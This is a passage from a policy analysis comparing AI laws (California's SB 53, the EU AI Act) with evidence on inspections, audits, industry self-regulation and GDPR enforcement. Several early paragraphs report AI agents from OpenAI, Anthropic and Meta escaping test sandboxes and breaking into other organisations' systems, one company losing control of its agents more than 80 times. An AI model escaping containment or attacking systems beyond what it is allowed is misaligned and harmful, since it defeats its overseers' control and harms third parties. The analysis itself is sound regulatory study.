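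The state still has to prove these claims. If it succeeds, the older laws could change OpenAI's practices more than SB 53 could. SB 53's main sanction is a capped penalty, while the state is seeking an injunction that could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public also shows how a company's voluntary assurances can matter legally without a special AI law.

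SB 53 might have supported a case too. OpenAI wrote in its legal framework that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments), with outward connections restricted by default. The state could argue that the break-in showed OpenAI had not done this. OpenAI could answer that the agents were in a sandbox and escaped through a flaw, and that it never promised in the framework to rule out such flaws. The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

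### The EU's rules for the same models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI's legal framework also serves as the public summary that the code requires. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not the duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

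Under the EU's AI Act, developers give much of the detail about their models to regulators rather than the public. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts these disclosures with the public reports required by California's SB 53. Having less public information makes it harder for outsiders such as the Midas Project to find breaches in Europe, but the European Commission has stronger powers to look for them itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

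Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' internal tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to address risks from the models' development as well as their use. The Commission could argue that a test stopped being internal when the agents attacked another company. If the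 lawyers are right, the Act, like SB 53, does not fully cover dangerous models that their developers have not yet released.

### Documents, practices and outcomes

The evidence is strongest for the early steps between a law and its intended effect.

| | What has changed | How much the laws explain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anthropic and OpenAI published legal frameworks; five leading developers made their frameworks fuller | Probably a lot, since companies wrote some of these documents specifically to comply |
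| Practices | OpenAI paused some training and monitored its models more closely | Probably little, since it acted after the break-in and SB 53 did not require the monitoring |
| Outcomes | Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems | Unknown, since nobody has comparable counts from before the laws |

The laws may still have made a difference despite the break-ins. More capable agents may escape more often even if companies take more care, and the laws may have led developers to prevent other incidents. A comparison group is also hard to find. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois, and New York's law closely follows California's SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). All three states regulate the same few developers, so comparing states would not isolate the effect of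 SB 53.

Researchers could instead compare different kinds of tests within one company. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not, for example, racial bias in a model's answers. Suppose a developer completed its planned tests for catastrophic risk on two of five models in 2025 and on all five in 2026, while the number of models that got all their planned bias tests rose from two to three. If the developer had become more cautious in general, that could explain one additional model for each kind of test, and the law might explain the other two models tested for catastrophic risk. But the developer might also have worried more about catastrophic risk because its models had become more dangerous, so researchers would need internal messages or plans showing why it added the tests.

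Most of the records that would show what these laws have changed inside companies are confidential. Companies send their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 exempts these assessments, along with incident and whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must keep the removed text for five years. A researcher with access to both the full and published versions could check whether the published summaries were fair.

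From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low incident count would be hard to interpret, because developers only have to report events that meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the figure in California's complaint is right, the state could record no incidents for a period in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

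## What inspections, audits and self-regulation achieved in other industries

Factory regulators have much better data than AI regulators. Governments have counted injuries and measured pollution for decades, and in a few places officials randomly chose which firms to inspect or audit. Researchers can therefore check whether a rule reduced injuries or pollution, as well as whether firms produced the right documents.

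### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industries and regions. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

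The inspected firms later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury claims cost 26 percent less. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

One study of workplace inspections counted insurance claims instead of using firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even when the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. The incident totals that California must publish under SB 53 could mislead in the same way if AI developers become more careful about reporting.

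Inspections did not noticeably hurt the firms. About 4 percent of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 6 percent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for jobs than for sales, because the 95 percent confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, while the interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent.

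The study's design was weaker than that of a clinical trial, to which Levine compared it. The researchers did not know which firms had entered the lottery and lost, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

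The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not chosen. Inspectors reached about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, which implies that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

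The 4 percent figure is probably too low, because inspectors visited 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so even the lower estimate would make it a good use of public money.

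The AI rule closest to factory inspection is the European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Both let officials examine the hazard directly instead of reading a company's account of it. But the Commission's evaluators would often have to work out what a safe model looks like, whereas a factory inspector already knows that a saw needs a guard.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

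In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Because each plant chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported high readings could lose the customer. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This suggests that many auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

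Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements.
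- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings of fine particles from boilers, an air pollutant, fell just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it).

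| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for this pollutant, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

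Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. This figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction was only 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported the truth.

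Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors and engineers might have learned to collude if it had continued. Duflo and colleagues estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but called the figures far from definitive.

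Under New York's Local Law 144, each employer hires its own auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. OpenAI also chose who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Paying auditors from a common pool, as Guha and colleagues propose, would copy one part of Gujarat's new system. A fuller version would also have the regulator assign the auditor and pay a second one to repeat some of the tests. But New York's hiring law sets no pass mark, so the city would have no limit to enforce even if the audits were honest.

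### Why more inspections can achieve little

During the auditor trial, the same researchers tested whether more frequent inspections would reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

Their explanation is that the regulator had already been visiting the plants it suspected most. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Random visits therefore went mostly to plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, though this figure comes from simulations using a statistical model of the regulator's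 decisions, not from a direct comparison in the trial. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Johnson and colleagues calculated that the US federal safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

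Inspecting a random sample of employers would show New York how many break its hiring law, but these results suggest the city would probably reduce discrimination more by concentrating on employers that use software to reject large numbers of applicants.

### Plans that plants write for themselves

SB 53 lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and American states have tried a similar approach to pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that made manufacturing plants review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing the risk. The laws did not set the method or the amount of the reduction. Bennear compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect.

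Plants covered by the laws reported releasing about 30 percent less toxic material than they otherwise would have. The effect was measurable for about six years after a state adopted its law. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also used the fact that states adopted such programmes at different times, found strong evidence that the programmes could affect pollution.

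This is some of the best evidence that making firms write plans can produce more than paperwork. One likely explanation is that managers had never looked closely at where their chemicals went. A manager who has to list every use of a solvent may find a leaking valve or a cheaper substitute. Firms make the easiest savings first, which could also explain why the effect did not last.

The plants estimated their own releases, so some of the reduction could reflect more favourable estimates. States that adopted the laws may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways, which could explain part of the difference between states. The 1986 federal requirement to publish releases cannot alone explain that difference, because it applied to plants in every state.

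California's SB 53 is stricter than some of these laws in one respect, because it requires AI developers to follow their frameworks. Massachusetts required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. However, AI developers have less financial incentive to plan. Planning can pay for itself when a plant finds a way to use less solvent, whereas a developer that discovers it needs another month of safety tests has to spend more. Planning may therefore achieve less in AI unless it also reveals faults that customers would notice.

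### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest precedent for the promises AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul. The industry's American trade association created it after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. From 1989, members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

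The codes specified what members had to manage but not how much they had to improve. A company could in theory meet the duty to keep reducing waste just by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each member assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same part of the industry.

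Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, but members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 points among members. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm.

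Companies that joined also tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't. A poor performer has more to gain from a respectable label, especially if nobody checks whether it deserves one. By contrast, the first companies to sign the White House commitments appear to have been those already closest to complying.

The study measured only routine toxic emissions. Responsible Care also covered accidents, emergency planning and transport, and members may have improved more in those areas. King and Lenox suggested that members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their emissions look higher at the start.

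King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the self-regulation of American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry's own institute inspected plants, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if a plant ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cited earlier research that judged this scheme highly successful, and concluded that self-regulation may need penalties and well-informed outsiders to apply them.

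The chemical association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called the addition of mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". King, citing a federal report, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped to improve the programme.

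Certification fixes the most obvious weakness, because a company can no longer just declare that it complies. But an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has the required procedures, not that its emissions have fallen. Companies also usually pay their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. To measure certification's effect, researchers would have to compare members' emissions with those of similar non-members before and after the requirement took effect.

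### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft but, as the law allows, authorises employees of manufacturers to check many parts of a design on its behalf. It does this because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency does not have enough staff to check everything itself.

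Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

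The Boeing case shows how delegation can fail even where a regulator has detailed standards and can refuse approval. The FAA needed Boeing to tell it which changes mattered, and Boeing had a commercial reason to present the aircraft as needing little new training. But one aircraft cannot show whether delegation makes flying more dangerous overall. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and US passenger airlines went about nine years without a fatal crash between 2009 and 2018.

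The closest AI case is under California's SB 53, where a developer judges whether a model needs the safeguards in the developer's own framework, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. California relies on the company even more than the FAA relied on Boeing, because the state neither writes the safety standard nor approves the model before release.

### What a small number of developers changes

A regulator of frontier AI has only a handful of companies to watch, which makes some of these methods easier to use and others less effective. It could inspect every developer each year rather than choosing companies by lottery. It would still have to choose which models, tests and records to examine, and the Indian and American research suggests starting where it expects the worst problems.

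Random checks on auditors would be less of a deterrent in frontier AI than in industries with more companies, because each auditor would have fewer clients. Suppose an auditor fakes one report for each client, and a second auditor repeats a random 20 percent of the reports. An auditor with ten clients has an 89 percent chance of having at least one faked report checked, compared with 36 percent for an auditor with two clients. A regulator of frontier AI should therefore have someone repeat part of every audit, which would be feasible with so few companies.

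Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI, since few organisations can test a frontier model well. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where they need a long time to understand a client. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give auditors and companies more time to become friendly.

Self-regulation could work better in AI than it did in chemicals because five developers can watch each other more easily than 1,500 firms can, and each has more to lose if the public turns against the whole industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that an industry often suffers collectively when it fails to self-regulate. But the nuclear companies that cooperated successfully faced limited competition because governments regulated their markets. AI developers compete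 intensely, so the nuclear example is weak evidence that they would cooperate without a regulator behind them.

### Products that change every few months

Inspections of AI models probably won't have the lasting effects of factory inspections, because a safeguard fitted to one model may not work on the next, whereas a guard fitted to a saw can protect workers for years. An inspection of an AI developer is more likely to have a lasting effect if it changes something the company reuses, such as the isolated environment where it runs tests or the rule about who can delay a release.

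To let a second auditor repeat the first one's tests, an AI developer would also have to keep an unchanged copy of the model, along with the settings and software used in the first test. In Gujarat, the typical repeat reading of a plant under the new system came ten days after the original. If a developer updated its model during a similar gap, two honest auditors could get different results.

The Boeing case also suggests that developers should have to report changes they make after an evaluation, such as giving a model new tools or letting it work longer without supervision. The regulator would have to check some of their records to know whether they had reported these changes.

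### Rare disasters and uncertain measurements

Researchers could detect the effect of workplace inspections because injuries were common. The federal estimate of 2.4 injuries prevented, a reduction of 9 percent, implies that a typical workplace would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. AI catastrophes would be far rarer. If each of five developers had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be 61 percent. A law that halved each developer's risk would raise that to 78 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about whether the law worked, even if it had halved the risk.

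Researchers could count near misses instead, such as escapes from test environments that injure nobody, but SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident leaves many of these out. Even with a broader definition, researchers would need to know how often developers used their models, since more use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

Measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat trial to copy for AI. The law limited particle emissions from boilers to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could measure them in the same place with the same equipment. There is no agreed way to measure the risk that an AI model will deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon. One auditor might find a dangerous ability that another missed because they asked different questions. If a regulator paid auditors for matching each other's results, the auditors might choose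 simple tests that always give the same answer and stop looking for unexpected dangers.

Some audit tasks are easier for a second auditor to repeat, such as checking whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether the results match the original logs and whether the model still refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. A regulator could pay auditors for accuracy on these tasks and separately reward those who find new faults that others can reproduce.

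The effect sizes in these studies are therefore a poor guide to AI, and there is little reason to expect an AI inspection to reduce harm by 9 percent or a safety plan to reduce it by 30 percent. The finding about auditors' incentives is more likely to apply, because an AI auditor who depends on a developer for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The Responsible Care result also gives some reason to doubt AI developers' promises when nobody checks them, although these developers are fewer and more visible than chemical companies.

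## What European privacy law changed and what it cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a closer comparison for AI law than factory inspections. It covers software companies and applies to foreign firms with users in Europe. Like SB 53, it leaves firms to work out many of the details. It took effect in May 2018, so economists have had years to measure how firms responded.

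The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email or internet address. A firm needs a legal basis for using such data, such as consent, a contract with the person, or its own "legitimate interest". It must also keep records of how it uses the data, protect it, report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and correct or delete data when a person has the right to request this. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Most fines are far smaller. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) collected 1,730 published fines. The largest was €1.2 billion, for Meta, and a quarter were under €2,000.

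### How much data firms kept

Demirer and colleagues also analysed seven years of records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power. They compared firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and earlier usage. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than expected from the American firms' trend.

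The 26 percent gap compares European firms with American ones, so European firms could still have been storing more data than before. If the American firms' storage had grown from 100 units to 150, a 26 percent gap would put the European firms at 111.

The researchers could see firms' cloud activity but not what the data was, so the study measures privacy only indirectly. A shop that deletes old customers' addresses and a factory that stops keeping temperature readings both store less data, but only the shop's deletion protects customers. Some firms may also have moved data to their own servers or another provider. This probably explains little of the fall, because the results were similar for start-ups, which tend to rely entirely on the cloud, and for firms that used a single provider. The sample leaves out firms with data centres on both continents, which would exclude the largest AI developers.

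Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a law changed how firms handle technology, because it has a large control group and measures what firms did instead of what they wrote.

The researchers then estimated that data must have become 22 percent more expensive on average to explain the change, with a larger increase for software firms (28 percent) and a smaller one for big firms. But data accounted for only 23 percent of what firms spent on data and computing, and most firms spend much more on other things, such as staff. Total production costs therefore rose by about 0.6 percent in software and 0.1 percent in manufacturing, and by €18 billion a year across the industries studied. These figures leave out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, as well as any lost innovation and the value of privacy.

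Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised European firms' data costs by about 20 percent compared with American firms, according to PPC Land (2026). That is close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but he gave less context, so people could easily think that firms' total costs had risen by a fifth. The burden on a frontier developer could still be well above 0.6 percent, since data and computing make up much more of its budget.

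### Tracking and consent notices

Websites track visitors partly through cookies, small files stored on a visitor's device that can identify the same person later. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study of 2,000 popular sites, which found that consent tools reduced tracking, although 90 percent of the sites still used cookies that could identify individuals. American sites changed in much the same way as European ones, so using them as a control group would have hidden the law's effect.

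Another study in the review followed websites from February to September 2018. Tracking decreased mainly on privately run sites and barely changed on those of public institutions. The study compared sites with their own past, so it cannot separate the GDPR's effect from other changes in online advertising that year, but the largest decrease was in tracking for advertising, which the law made hardest to justify.

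The evidence on consent notices is much less favourable. European law requires a clear act of consent, so a pre-ticked box or continued scrolling does not count. Under the UK regulator's guidance, a notice must not make "agree" more prominent than "reject". In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from the law.

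That figure measures compliance at one moment, with no comparison group or earlier data, so it cannot show whether the GDPR improved the notices. An earlier study of Europe's older cookie rules gives some reason for pessimism, because it found that the share of websites breaking them stayed the same for four years.

A badly designed notice also affects what people choose. The researchers showed 40 participants different designs as they browsed, and consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page had no button to refuse. A website that earns money from tracking therefore has a reason to leave the button off that page. Doing so is close to paper compliance, because the site displays the notice but makes it hard to refuse.

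The problem persisted after 2019. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a study of 300 news sites in which 43 percent of the notices made refusing harder than it needed to be. It also reports a €150 million fine on Google for a notice that showed the option to refuse only after an extra click.

Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators focus on the companies that make the consent tools, since correcting one tool could fix the notices on many sites. New York's hiring law instead places its duties on each employer.

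### Lost apps and market concentration

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most alarming estimate of the GDPR's harm. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

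These figures measure activity, mainly by comparing the same store before and after the law. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns objected that the study had no control condition and had probably overestimated the exits. For example, if Google had removed abandoned or low-quality apps for its own reasons in the same months, a before-and-after comparison would count those removals as an effect of the GDPR. Counting apps also gives a torch app with ten users the same weight as a map app with millions.

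The fall in new apps might matter more than the exits. Nobody knows in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving their number could deprive users of some very good ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated this loss with a model of the market, comparing the store in the long run with and without the GDPR. In the model, the law reduced consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third.

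Consumer surplus is a measure of welfare, but this estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on how many exits and missing entries the GDPR caused. It also does not count the benefits of privacy. The NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the same research, reports that European apps became less intrusive. Whether that justifies the loss of choice depends on how highly someone values privacy.

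Privacy rules can also strengthen large companies. A website that worries about liability might drop five small advertising firms and keep Google, which reduces the number of companies tracking its visitors but increases Google's share of the business. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies that found that advertising became more concentrated after the GDPR. These results describe the structure of the market and do not by themselves show whether people paid more or had less privacy. Demirer and colleagues also found that costs rose less for big firms, which supports the sceptics' concern that fixed compliance duties favour established companies.

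The economist Garrett Johnson reviewed this literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) and found that it had "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms", including weaker performance, less competition and less innovation. He also found some objective improvements in privacy.

Johnson also explains why the law's costs and benefits are hard to compare. Good control groups are scarce, and both compliance and enforcement vary. The law can also change the data researchers use. If 100 of a website's 1,000 visitors refuse tracking, its statistics may show 900 visitors, and an economist could mistake the missing 100 for lost business. Companies record their sales, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the embarrassment or fraud that people avoided because a firm no longer held their data. A longer list of measured costs is therefore weak evidence that the costs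 exceed the benefits.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Privacy regulators have also used the GDPR directly against AI developers. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

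In April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, and Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists them. The table, based largely on Chiara's *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (2025), compares these conditions with OpenAI's response.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how ChatGPT uses personal data, before people sign up | 30 April | Expanded its privacy policy and linked to it from the sign-up page |
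| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Added an online form |
| Let people correct false output about themselves, or have it erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Added a way to request erasure |
| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age, then introduce real age checks | 30 April for asking, 30 September for checks | Asked users to confirm their age, and later hired a company to verify it |
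| Agree on a public information campaign with the Garante and run it on radio, television, newspapers and the internet | 15 May | Ran a campaign online and in two newspapers without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the order. By then OpenAI had added the privacy information, the objection form and the age question (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that all European users could now keep their conversations out of training. The Garante said that some of the new information was also available outside Europe (ANSA, 2023, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*).

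The order almost certainly caused most of these changes. The Garante specified them, and OpenAI made them within about two weeks and described them as meeting the regulator's conditions. No study of SB 53 has traced a product change to the law as clearly.

It is less certain how much the changes protected people. A child could get past the first age check by giving a false answer, and few people are likely to look for an objection form. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its existing models. The order also did not settle whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training on personal data.

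### Why the fine did not survive

The Garante kept investigating and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58 percent of its 2023 turnover. It found that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, had told people too little about how it used their data and had no age checks. It also penalised OpenAI for not reporting the March breach to the Garante and for the inadequate media campaign. It counted OpenAI's later corrections in the company's favour.

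OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the GDPR. It did so because the wrong country's regulator had imposed the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that base is. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and nearly nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

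The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish base existed. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, relying on an opinion in which the EU's board of data protection authorities said pending cases should move to the new lead regulator. The court held that the Garante's authority depended on whether it had already reached a final decision.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the judgment, argues that this could leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, because Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist then. If the analysis is right, a company under investigation in several countries could defeat all the pending cases by opening an office in one of those countries shortly before a fine. PPC Land instead says the unresolved questions are now for Ireland to decide, at least in principle. No higher court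 has settled the matter.

The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because the European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. A developer cannot change who regulates those models by opening an office in another member state.

### Meta's delayed training

Ireland's regulator had a larger effect on Meta without imposing a fine. Meta planned to train AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. In June 2024, after intensive discussions with the regulator, Meta agreed to pause the plan. It began training in May 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

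During the pause, Meta gave users clearer notices and a better way to object, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the models' output. The regulator also asked the EU board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the board adopted one in December 2024.

This case went further than Italy's because it affected how a developer trained its models as well as what it told users. The delay of almost a year was also much longer than the two-week pause in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. But Meta eventually used the posts, and people who wanted theirs left out had to object. Whether this protected privacy depends on how many people saw the notice and how well Meta removed personal details, which a description of the safeguards does not show.

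The Cross-Border Data Forum says that OpenAI and other companies would not have made their European privacy changes voluntarily. The timing supports this for the opt-out form that Italy demanded. The claim is less certain for broader changes, such as opening a European office, because a company with millions of European customers might have opened one anyway.

In both cases, the regulator had leverage because the company could not use something valuable until it satisfied the regulator. OpenAI lost its Italian users immediately, whereas the fine came 19 months after the order and never took effect. The threat of a fine may have helped persuade the companies to cooperate, but the interruption gave them a reason to act quickly.

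### How much weak enforcement explains

Fines under the GDPR are rare. PPC Land cites official figures showing that 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, said in 2025 that Ireland had collected 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on major companies, with billions of euros still under appeal.

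For the developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine under the GDPR would be $800 million. If the chance of paying it were 1.3 percent, the expected penalty would be $10.4 million, about half the $20 million the developer would lose by delaying a release for two weeks. The real chance could be higher or lower, because some cases involve no breach and many breaches never become cases.

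Regulators still impose fines. Italy fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026, partly over weak protection for children, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. Garante Privacy's *Facebook* later announced an €805 million fine for Meta. But an announced fine may not be paid. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

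It is hard to argue that the GDPR changed only documents. Stored data and tracking fell, and even *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, which emphasises the harm to start-ups and competition, reports that the law altered how businesses use data. Sceptics can still cite the hidden refusal buttons and the costs to small firms as evidence that the law produced a lot of paperwork for limited privacy, though defenders can blame the poor consent notices on regulators who rarely punished them.

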